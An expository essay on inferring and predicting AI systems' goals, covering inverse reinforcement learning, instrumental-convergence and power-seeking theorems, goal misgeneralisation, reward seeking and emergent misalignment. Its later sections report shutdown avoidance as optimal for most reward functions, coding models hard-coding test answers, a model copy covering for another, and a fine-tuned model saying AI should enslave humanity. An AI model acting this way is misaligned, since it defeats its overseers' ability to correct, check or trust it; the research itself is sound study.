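Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with rewards and looks for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer an agent's goals, represented as rewards, from its actions. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave methods for doing this when the observed behaviour is optimal. The observer knows the possible states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the agent's policy, which is the action the agent takes in each state.

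Even with all this information, many reward functions fit. Let $V(s')$ be the total reward that the agent can expect from state $s'$ onwards if it keeps to its policy, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose that rewards depend only on the state. Then, as Oh sets out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the policy's action $a^*$ is optimal in state $s$ if, for every other action $a$,

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a^*)\, V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')$$

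If every reward is zero, every $V$ is zero and the condition becomes $0 \ge 0$, which holds for every policy. The agent gains nothing whatever it does, so no other policy would be better. Researchers usually rule out this answer with a second criterion, as *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains. For example, they may choose the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That gives a single answer, but the researchers chose the criterion, and the agent's actual rewards may be different.

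Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Suppose a robot goes from a hallway into a room and then onto a charger, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%. One reward function gives it 10 for stepping onto the charger and nothing for anything else, so the trip is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 from the hallway. Another gives it 9 for entering the room and nothing for stepping onto the charger, but takes away 10 if it goes back to the hallway and 1 for every step it waits in the room. The trip is again worth 9, and the two functions also give the same value to every other route from the hallway. An observer can use either to predict what the robot will do, even in a different building. Researchers call this kind of change to a reward function potential shaping.

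Other ambiguities show up only when the environment changes. Suppose a robot can either take a safe option worth 0.5 or press a button that opens one of two doors, left or right, with equal probability.

| What the robot values | Average value of pressing, left door opens 50% of the time | Average value of pressing, left door opens 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for either door | 1 | 1 |
| 2 for the left door, 0 for the right | 1 | 0.2 |

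Both robots press the button at first. If a technician then adjusts the button so that the left door opens only 10% of the time, the first robot keeps pressing and the second takes the safe option. An observer could not have told them apart before the change, no matter how long she watched, because pressing had the same average value for both.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for any reward function and any change in where some actions lead, another reward function fits the old behaviour equally well and gives those actions any average values we choose after the change. The theorem requires that rewards can depend on where an action leads. If they depend only on the current state and the action, this ambiguity disappears, but then the model can't describe a robot whose reward depends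 on which door opens.

### Separating preferences from irrationality

So far we have assumed that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without that assumption. They had people in mind, whose mistakes follow regular patterns, but the mathematics applies equally to machines. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, the procedure that turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

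Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the given policy. So even an observer who knows what an agent would do in every possible situation can't rule out any reward function without assuming something about the planner.

Suppose a robot always turns left at a junction with a red ball on the left and a blue ball on the right. It may prefer the red ball and pick its best option. It may prefer the blue ball but reliably pick its worst option. Or it may turn left from habit, whatever is there. We can test these explanations by moving the balls, and then by adding a charger, which the robot's designers have told us it values more than either ball.

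| Arrangement | Prefers red, picks its best option | Prefers blue, picks its worst option | Turns left from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red left, blue right | Left | Left | Left |
| Blue left, red right | Right | Right | Left |
| Blue left, charger straight ahead, red right | Straight ahead | Right | Left |

Swapping the balls identifies the habit, but the other two robots both follow the red ball to the right. Moving the balls again won't help us tell these two apart, because an agent makes the same choices if we reverse its preferences and also make it pick its worst option. The charger helps only because the designers have told us how much the robot values it. Without that information, if the robot went straight ahead to the charger, we could still say that it hates the charger more than anything and picks its worst option.

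This ambiguity matters less for predicting a system's choices than for finding out what it wants. If two explanations predict the same choice in every situation the robot could face, a forecaster can use whichever is more convenient. But their predictions can differ if developers improve the planner. A robot that wanted the red ball will keep going to it, perhaps by a shorter route, while one that was picking its worst option may start going to the blue ball. An observer has also usually seen only some of a system's choices, and explanations that fit those equally well may predict different choices next, as the habit explanation does here.

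### Why simplicity does not settle it

It is tempting to dismiss the robot that picks its worst option as a needlessly complicated story. Armstrong and Mindermann test this response by measuring the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. They find that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation that fits:

- The agent wants nothing and acts from habit.
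- The agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever action its policy takes and 0 for any other, and always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets a reward of −1 for whatever action its policy takes and 0 for any other, and always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The second explanation is almost the same as the twitching robot's utility function. We can write a program for any of these explanations by adding a few lines to a program for the policy. Any rival explanation that fits the behaviour must also generate the policy, so its program can't be much shorter.

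Preferring the shortest program that reproduces a system's behaviour can help a forecaster predict its next action, but it doesn't settle whether the system is pursuing a goal or following a habit. Although a table of a chess program's moves in every position would be far longer than the rules of chess and the goal of winning, the shortest program that produces this table may be the chess program itself. The "habit" can then contain the whole search for winning moves, so explaining the moves as a habit doesn't require a longer program than explaining them by a goal.

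The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe the agent's biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of these people's preferences would have to include the size of each effect. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the reasonable explanation is longer, partly because many attempts to find a simple theory of human rationality have failed.

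Armstrong and Mindermann's result also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language that expresses the reasonable explanation as a single symbol, which would make it the simplest. They exclude such languages as unreasonable, although nobody has a settled definition of a reasonable one. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. Penalising only complicated rewards fails because a habit needs no rewards, and penalising only complicated planners fails because the other two absurd explanations have very simple planners.

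### What the remedies assume

Economists face a similar problem when they estimate preferences from market data. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, says their "defining challenge" is to tell the true model apart from others that fit the same observations. They deal with this partly by making assumptions about the model's form, and researchers who study AI systems can do the same.

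One option is to assume that utility depends on only a few stated features. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assume that an expert's reward is a weighted sum of features the observer already knows. For a driver, these might be speed, distance from other cars and collisions. A useful model must be able to turn out wrong, and this one can, because no weighting of those features can reproduce the twitching robot's utility function. The clinic's two costs restricted utility in the same way.

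The observer has to choose the right features, though. If the clinic's system also weighs a patient's age and the observer leaves it out, she will misread the system's decisions about older patients as evidence about the two costs. Abbeel and Ng guarantee that their method will perform nearly as well as the expert, by the expert's own standards, but not that it will recover the expert's rewards. That guarantee is enough for copying a driver on the same roads, but it is much weaker support for predicting what the driver would do if the roads changed.

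Another option is to assume a particular noise model. Noisy choices can then reveal more than perfectly consistent ones, because how often an agent makes mistakes depends on how strongly it prefers one option. In the logit model, if we know that $\tau$ is 0.1 and a system chooses A over B 88% of the time, A's utility must be about 0.2 higher. If it always chose A, we would learn only that A's utility was higher. Skalse and colleagues show that when the noise level is known, the policy determines the reward function except for potential shaping and the kind of ambiguity in the button example.

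But the accuracy of the result depends on the noise model. Suppose the robot turns left from habit 99 times in 100. An observer who assumes logit noise will conclude that it values the red ball more than the blue one by $\tau \ln 99$, or about $4.6\tau$. She has mistaken a habit for a strong preference, and watching more turns at the same junction will make her more confident in that conclusion.

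Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no realistic model of human behaviour will be completely free of such errors. Most work assumes, for instance, that people are neutral about risk and discount the future at a constant rate, and psychologists have evidence against both. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred rewards, although the errors shrank as the models improved. They also report that one of the attempts to learn the planner from data ran into serious practical difficulties.

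Observing choices in many environments is the most direct way to rule out explanations. We identified the robot's habit this way as soon as we swapped the balls, and we could also have distinguished the two robots at the button. If an agent is optimal, observers can in principle remove all the ambiguity that matters for choice by watching it in enough environments that differ in what each action leads to. This assumes that the agent keeps the same preferences and that the observer knows how well it plans. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains even with unlimited environments, as the robots that both follow the red ball illustrate. For a trained AI system, researchers also have to choose environments in which its possible goals would lead to different actions.

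Researchers can also look inside an AI system. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. She calls his bet, which fits two explanations that involve different calculations. She may want his money, in which case she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls because it is above 50%. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, in which case she estimates that chance from his confident behaviour and calls because it is below 50%.

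Reading her algorithm could settle the matter, provided we know what its parts represent. A variable labelled "chance of winning" might measure something else, and a neural network's parts don't come with labels. Seeing a language model's scores for A and B isn't enough either, because a preference and a habit could produce the same scores. Researchers would need to understand the steps that led to them. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a representationalist approach of this sort, in which researchers search inside language models for the representations that would constitute their beliefs and desires.

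### Interpretationism

Perhaps it is a mistake to look for a system's real goals beyond what it does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires can be a good way to predict it. Goldstein and Lederman define having beliefs and desires as being well predicted in this way, and Smolin and Wilder adopted their definition. Philosophers call this view interpretationism.

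Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that, if interpretationism is right, a language model's use of new names to refer to new things is evidence that it has beliefs, desires and intentions, whatever its internal states look like. Goldstein and Levinstein consider a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* On that approach, two systems with identical behaviour might still differ in whether they have desires.

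Interpretationism avoids part of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. It assumes that the agent is rational, so it rules out the reading on which a robot always picks its worst option. If two attributions of beliefs and desires predict equally well in every possible situation, an interpretationist can also deny that one of them must be the true one. However, she may read mistakes as preferences. People often fail at things they could have done, which doesn't mean they wanted to fail. She can allow for some lapses, but then she needs a way to decide which choices are lapses, and that is another assumption about the planner.

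The twitching robot is a problem for the interpretationist too. Its utility function accounts for every twitch, so by a loose standard it desires to do exactly what it does. She can answer that attributing desires to a system has to predict its behaviour better, or more simply, than describing its wiring does. This excludes the twitching robot but allows a chess program, whose next move we can often predict by assuming it wants to win, even if we know nothing about its code.

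A forecaster who accepts interpretationism still has to choose between explanations before seeing all the evidence. If the robot has only ever seen the red ball on the left, "it wants the red ball" and "it turns left" predict its past behaviour equally well. On the interpretationist view, the robot's desires depend partly on what it would do if someone swapped the balls, but the forecaster can only find that out by swapping them or learning how the robot works.

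## Predictions that hold for many different goals

A forecaster who doesn't know a system's goal may still be able to predict some of its behaviour, if most of the goals it might have would lead it to do the same thing. For example, we can predict that a stranger entering a railway station will buy a ticket, even if we don't know where she is going.

### Instrumental convergence

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro predicted that advanced systems would protect themselves, improve themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals, whatever those goals were. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. A goal is instrumental if an agent pursues it to achieve something else, and convergent if it helps with many different final goals. For example, a system whose goal is to calculate digits of pi and a system whose goal is to paint a logo on the moon would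 both fail if someone switched them off too early.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that the thesis combines two claims. The first is that things like survival and resources would help an agent achieve most goals, and the second is that the agent will probably pursue them. The second does not follow from the first. A billion euros would help most people get what they want, but few try to become billionaires, because it would take years and probably fail. Similarly, a system whose only goal is to bring you milk as soon as possible has no reason to make itself more intelligent first, because that would delay the milk. A forecaster needs the second claim, which depends on the drawbacks and alternatives as well as the benefits.

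### Counting reward functions

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of the second claim for ideal agents. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, always knows which state it is in, and knows how likely each action is to lead to each next state. It follows an optimal policy for its reward function, which depends only on the state. They asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

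Suppose a robot stands at a junction. If it goes left, it enters a closet and stays there for good. If it goes right, it enters a hall, from which it can go to the kitchen, the study or the garage, and it stays for good in whichever room it picks. We don't know what the robot wants, so we draw the reward for each place independently from the same distribution, say evenly between 0 and 1. If the robot hardly discounts the future, one step in the hall counts for almost nothing compared with all the time it will spend in the final room. It therefore heads for the best of the four rooms. Each room is equally likely to be the best, so

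$$P(\text{right}) = P\big(\max(R_{\text{kitchen}}, R_{\text{study}}, R_{\text{garage}}) > R_{\text{closet}}\big) = \frac{3}{4}$$

The result depends on how much weight the robot gives to later steps. A robot that considers only its next step compares the closet with the hall, and is as likely to go left as right.

We can get the same three quarters without drawing anything at random. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be distributed among the four rooms in 24 ways. The closet gets the largest reward in six of these, and a patient robot goes right in the other 18. Turner and colleagues define "most" in this way. They rearrange a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way and count how many of the resulting functions favour each action. The count becomes a probability only if we consider every arrangement equally likely. They acknowledge that the arrangements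 may not be equally likely, since developers usually try to specify a good reward function.

Their theorems extend this reasoning to much larger environments. Roughly, if the set of lasting outcomes one choice can lead to contains a copy of the set another choice can lead to, the first choice is optimal at least as often. For example, suppose shutdown is a state the agent can never leave, and the agent could instead stay permanently in any of several other states. Then most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. This result applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, and it doesn't predict which route such an agent will take.

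Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the reward that an optimal agent could get from there, averaged across many reward functions. With rewards drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the closet has a power of 0.5. The hall has a power of 0.75, because that is the average of the largest of three draws. So the robot usually gains power by going right.

But the action that leads to more power is not always the one that most goals favour. Suppose one path leads to a landing with access to three rooms, while another leads straight to two of those rooms, and the robot gets no reward on the way. The robot has more power at the landing, but it should go there only if the third room is the best, because it can reach the other two faster by the direct path. If each room is equally likely to be the best, the robot chooses the landing with probability one third, the same figure that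 *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives for its own counterexample.

The count also depends on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose the robot can stand in the closet facing the door, the shelves or the wall, and we give each position its own reward. Each side then has three end states, and the probability of going right falls to one half. This is Maurice's problem again, because an observer has to decide which differences the agent might care about. If a robot could care about who switched it off, or on which day, shutdown also counts as many outcomes.

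### From optimal agents to trained ones

No trained system is perfectly optimal, but the counting argument doesn't need optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the argument requires only a "retargetable" procedure, meaning one that developers can redirect from one outcome to another by changing its settings, such as the rewards.

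One of their examples is the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three endings. The player can die at once, or stay alive and end up with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to give these endings utilities of 10, 5 and 0:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Agent that picks the best ending | Agent that picks the worst ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death | Apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death | Cherry |
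| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | Apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | Death |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | Death |

Both agents survive in four of the six cases, so the forecaster can make this prediction without solving Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of telling such agents apart. Turner and Tadepalli prove more generally that if every setting that leads to outcome A has $n$ rearrangements of its own that lead to outcome B, then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to B as to A; here $n$ is 2.

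A procedure is not retargetable if it always picks death or isn't competent enough to reach the alternatives. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to get past deadly traps to leave the first room. DQN, an early reinforcement learning algorithm, explored too little to ever get out, so no choice of rewards could have trained it to leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will be more retargetable, partly because developers value algorithms they can train for many different tasks. If so, predictions of this kind should fit future systems better than current ones.

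Their theorem still relies on counting settings, but developers don't choose settings at random, and training rules out many goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask what happens if we count only the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training.

Suppose developers train a cleaning robot in a house and then move it to an office, where it can shut itself down for the first time. The training ruled out goals that would have made the robot act differently in the house. But it did not constrain the rewards for being in the office, so we can swap those rewards and still have a goal that fits the training.

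Suppose the robot gets the reward for shutting down only once, but can stay at a desk, a window or a charger and get that place's reward at every step. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, staying somewhere forever is worth ten times the reward for one step. Say shutting down is worth 5 and the three places are worth 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 per step. Staying at the best place is worth 3, so the robot shuts down. If we swap the 5 with the reward for any of the three places, staying there is worth 50 and the robot avoids shutdown. For every goal that leads the robot to shut down, there are three that lead it to stay on, so at least three quarters of the goals made by rearranging the same four rewards lead it to avoid shutdown. With $n$ places where the robot could stay, the share is at least $n/(n+1)$, so it is at least 90% with nine places.

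This result holds only if the robot learned a goal at all, rewards are never negative, the robot discounts the future only a little, and it cannot get from the office back to any situation it met in training. If rewards could be negative, a robot that lost a point for every step it spent running would have a reason to shut down. Krakovna and Kramar also make an assumption that is harder to accept than these, that training is equally likely to produce any of the goals that fit it. If the developers had trained the robot in the house to let people switch it off, it might have learned to let people in the office do so too, even though many other goals would fit its training equally well. Training experiments can test which goals agents learn, and some researchers have observed language models resisting shutdown, but counting the goals that fit is not evidence of which goals agents learn or of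 whether language models resist shutdown.

### Desires drawn at random

Gallow investigates the thesis by drawing an agent's desires at random. He grants for the sake of argument that we know nothing about what the agent wants, although he thinks it fair to object that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do it. The agent may care about anything that differs between two possible worlds, including which action it took. In this model, every possible world has the same expected desirability, and learning how much the agent likes one world gives us no information about how much it likes the others.

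In a single decision between two options, this agent is equally likely to prefer either, no matter how much power or money one of them brings. With $n$ options, it chooses each with a probability of at least $1/2^{n-1}$. With four options, each has at least a 12.5% chance of being chosen, so none can have more than a 62.5% chance.

Gallow nevertheless finds three biases. First, if the desires follow a bell curve, the agent is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. The value of an uncertain option is an average over several outcomes, so it is usually middling, while a certain outcome can be very good or very bad. This bias doesn't obviously favour gaining power, because an agent that made itself more intelligent might be less able to predict what it would do next.

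Second, the agent tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it can either keep its desires and later choose between A and B, or change them so that it will choose A. If it keeps them, it gets the better of A and B. If it changes them, it gets a third outcome, A with changed desires. If the values of all three outcomes are drawn from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best two times in three. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

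The third bias, towards options that leave more choices for later, is the one we saw at the junction. Gallow agrees that it exists, but denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again, for up to ten rounds. The agent can plan to take the safe option in any of the ten rounds or never, which makes eleven plans, and ten of them begin with Russian roulette. An agent that makes a plan and sticks to it will therefore probably play. An agent that reconsiders at every round is less likely to play at the start, but Gallow still expects it to favour playing.

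These results show how much the prediction depends on the choices available. They are consistent with Turner and colleagues, who also find that agents favour larger sets of outcomes. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that we often can't say which of an agent's options gives it more power. For example, a software agent choosing between a larger budget and access to a second data centre could do things with each that it couldn't do with the other. In such cases, we can't use the thesis to predict which option the agent will choose. The thesis is more useful when one option offers absolute or nearly absolute power, since that option would let the agent do almost anything the others would.

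### Reading incentives from a causal graph

Forecasters usually know more about a system than these counting arguments assume. They may know what its developers reward, though not how it will earn the reward. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses graphs to work out which variables such a system would benefit from observing and which from controlling.

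A causal influence diagram has a node for each decision, each utility and each other relevant variable. Arrows show what affects what, and an arrow into a decision shows what the system knows when it decides. Suppose a clinic has a system that writes appointment reminders, and scores it by how many patients turn up. Alarming wording worries patients, and worried patients are more likely to come:

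$$\text{reminder} \to \text{worry} \to \text{attendance} \to \text{score}$$

The graph has a few more arrows. The patient's habits affect both past attendance and attendance this time, and the system sees the record of past attendance before it writes the reminder. The system may therefore benefit from reading the record, which helps it predict who needs a stronger reminder. The wording also affects how many patients phone the clinic with questions, and the weather affects how many turn up.

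The system can have an incentive to control a variable if a chain of arrows runs from its decision through that variable to its utility.

| Variable | Can the reminder affect it? | Can it affect the score? | Possible incentive to control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attendance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Phone calls to the clinic | Yes | No | No |
| Weather | No | Yes | No |

If worry does raise attendance, we can predict that an optimal system will frighten patients, even though nobody rewarded it for frightening them. The clinic could remove this incentive by scoring the system on whether its reminders are accurate and arrive on time. Its wording might still frighten people, but that would not raise its score. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) has a similar pair of graphs, in which the incentive to control a variable disappears once that variable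 no longer influences the reward.

The original definition, from Everitt and colleagues, counted an incentive wherever the agent could get more utility if it were able to set the variable as it liked. The reminder system would get more utility if every day were sunny, but it can't control the weather, so this incentive doesn't help us predict what it will write. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticises the old definition for including events that an agent cannot feasibly bring about, and replaces it with one that covers only what the agent's decision can influence.

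To make the prediction about worry, the forecaster has to know which variables affect the utility, but not how much each one matters. The diagram shows only that an incentive is possible, and the incentive's strength depends on the numbers. She also has to get the causes right. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives two diagrams that imply the same probabilities whatever the agent does, but only the one with the true causal structure shows the agent's incentive to control a variable. Finally, the diagram describes a system that is optimal for the score the clinic wrote down, but a trained system may have learned to pursue something else, such as wording that resembles the reminders it saw in training.

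### What capable agents must know

The reminder system won't frighten patients on purpose unless it has learned, in some form, that alarming wording makes them more likely to come in. A forecaster therefore needs to know the system's beliefs as well as its incentives. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, meaning the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

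The agent receives a goal as an instruction, such as "reach the kitchen, then the garage". The goal's depth, $n$, is the number of steps it contains. For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, where $\delta$ is its failure rate.

The proof shows how to extract the model by giving the agent choices between two goals. Suppose a robot has to push a sticky door 100 times. It can aim for the door to open at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times, and its first move commits it to one of these. If the door opens on 70% of pushes, an optimal robot chooses "more than $k$" for every $k$ up to 69 and "at most $k$" from 70 onwards. An observer who has never seen the door can infer from the point where the robot switches that the door opens about 70% of the time. If $p$ is the true probability and $\hat{p}$ is the observer's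 estimate, the error satisfies

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If the true probability is 70%, the failure rate is 10% and the goals have a depth of 101, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points of the true value. With a depth of 1,001, it is within about 2. The bound is much less informative for rare events. For an accident with a probability of 0.1% and goals of depth 101, the possible error is almost five times the probability. An agent can therefore be competent at all these goals and still be badly wrong about rare accidents.

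Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The extracted models were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

Richens and colleagues prove, however, that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. Their original theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts randomly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions and requires success at far fewer goals. But if the agent acts randomly, its failure rate must be below one half,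 and the estimates are less accurate. Both papers assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which isn't true when someone can switch the agent off for good, as in the shutdown theorems.

These theorems give forecasters a reason to use the true probabilities as a first estimate of a capable system's beliefs. They provide stronger evidence than Savage's theorem because Richens and colleagues recover facts about the actual environment, whereas Savage's method can assign beliefs even to an agent that picks its actions at random and has learned nothing. But they show only that the agent's choices contain this information, not that the agent uses it to plan. Success at new goals also doesn't guarantee that the agent will cope with a changed environment. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier result by Richens and Everitt that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have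 learned a causal model, and they show that adapting can require more knowledge than achieving new goals does.

The theorems don't show what goals the agent itself has, because the goal is part of the instruction. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, the method takes the goal as given and infers the environment. A delivery robot that can reach any address on request must have learned the streets, but that doesn't tell us where it will go if the address on the parcel is ambiguous.

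## What training experiments show about goals in new environments

Developers know what they rewarded a system for, but a forecaster who uses that reward as the system's utility function, instead of inferring its goals, may be wrong. A system can earn every available reward in training while pursuing something else. Training, like inverse reinforcement learning, works only from behaviour, so it can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour. The system may then fail in a new environment where those goals lead to different behaviour.

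### A coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately produced this kind of failure in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and receives 10 points for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. A program generates new levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters then put it in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

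Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in the new environment but uses them for a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. An agent that fell into the first pit would also score badly, but only because it had lost its skills. They separate the two failures by asking whether

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is what the agent did in the new environment. The left side is the probability of that behaviour from an agent that pursues some reward, averaged over many possible rewards. The right side is its probability from a fixed rule with no goal, averaged over many rules. They calculated both sides only in a small grid world. For CoinRun they ran further experiments, which favoured "move right" over the rival explanation that the agent was heading for the tall wall at the end.

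An agent's success rate can hide its failure to learn the intended goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps still got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since anything that runs to the right will often bump into a coin on the way. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. When it missed the coin, it kept moving right instead of turning back.

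Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that had seen coins only in the rightmost 20% of each level learned to find them anywhere. But there is no general rule for how much variety in training is enough. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze and gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could appear, the agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

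It is also hard to predict which substitute goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues expect substitutes to be easier to learn than the intended goal, or to offer more frequent feedback, but several goals may fit that description. They trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in the reward favoured colour over shape. A third agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was nearly always worthwhile. When the experimenters made keys plentiful, the agent still tended to collect all of them before opening the remaining chests, even though this only delayed its reward. A forecaster reasoning from the reward, as in the arguments about instrumental convergence, would have predicted that the agent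 would stop collecting keys once it had enough.

Looking inside the CoinRun agent would not have given a simple answer either, because its two parts had learned different things. The actor, which picks the moves, had learned to move in a direction, while the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, had learned to value a location. An observer who treated the critic's estimates as the agent's utilities could therefore have mispredicted its moves.

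### Whether trained systems seek reward

Unlike the CoinRun agent, a language model learns a great deal about rewards and training from the text it is trained on. Some researchers expect that a capable enough model will learn to seek reward itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives the main reason: reward is a single, simple goal that works in every training task. A model that pursued it would not need separate goals for coding, customer service and mathematics.

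Turner, whose theorems on power-seeking concerned agents that are optimal for their reward, argues against this expectation in *Reward is not the optimization target*. His argument starts from what the reward does in a common family of training methods, called policy gradient methods. After the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the algorithm changes the network's weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

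The gradient term is the direction of change to the network that makes the action more probable. $\alpha$ is a fixed step size, and $G_t$, the return, is the sum of the rewards from that moment on, with later ones discounted by $\gamma$. Suppose an agent moves right, jumps and moves right again, and receives a reward of 10 for touching the coin on the third move. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the three actions have returns of 8.1, 9 and 10, and the algorithm strengthens each in that proportion. It strengthens whatever computation produced the moves, even if that computation didn't detect the coin. The reward sets the size of the change to the network, but the network doesn't need to represent the reward.

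Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. If developers reward an agent for eating pizza, a reward optimiser would rather get the reward and go without the pizza. Turner thinks training is more likely to strengthen the habits of thought that led the agent to pizza.

In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to policy gradient methods that do not build an explicit model of the environment. Critics reply that even these methods could train a network to plan how to get reward, if such planning earned more of it. That seems right. The formula shows that a trained system need not care about reward, but it doesn't rule out that some will.

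Reward hacking, in which a system earns reward by an unintended route, doesn't settle the dispute either. Coding models sometimes pass a faulty test by writing the expected answer into the program instead of solving the problem. A model that wants reward would do this, but so would one that had only picked up the habit. Redwood Research suggests an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training in an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. This is close to Turner's choice between pizza and reward. But a model may not believe the offer, and may behave well because it expects the developers to step in.

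Even if we knew that a system sought reward, we would still have to work out what it would do after training, when it may not receive any. Redwood Research acknowledges that this is ambiguous and suggests that the system may act as though it were still in training. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode* also distinguishes a model that wants reward for its current task from one that wants it for every model with the same weights. If developers use one copy to check another's work and reward it for reporting misconduct, the first kind of model has a good reason to report the other copy, while the second kind might cover for it.

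### Narrow fine-tuning and broad changes

In the CoinRun experiments, the environment changed after training and the agent's goal turned out to be narrower than the reward. Language models have shown a different pattern, in which fine-tuning on one kind of task changes what they do on many others. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes experiments that fine-tuned language models to write computer code with security holes. According to Nature Asia, OpenAI's GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before fine-tuning and did so more than 80% of the time afterward. The fine-tuned model also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, including an answer that AI should enslave humanity, while the original model gave none. Betley and colleagues call this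 emergent misalignment, where misalignment means acting against the developers' intentions or people's interests.

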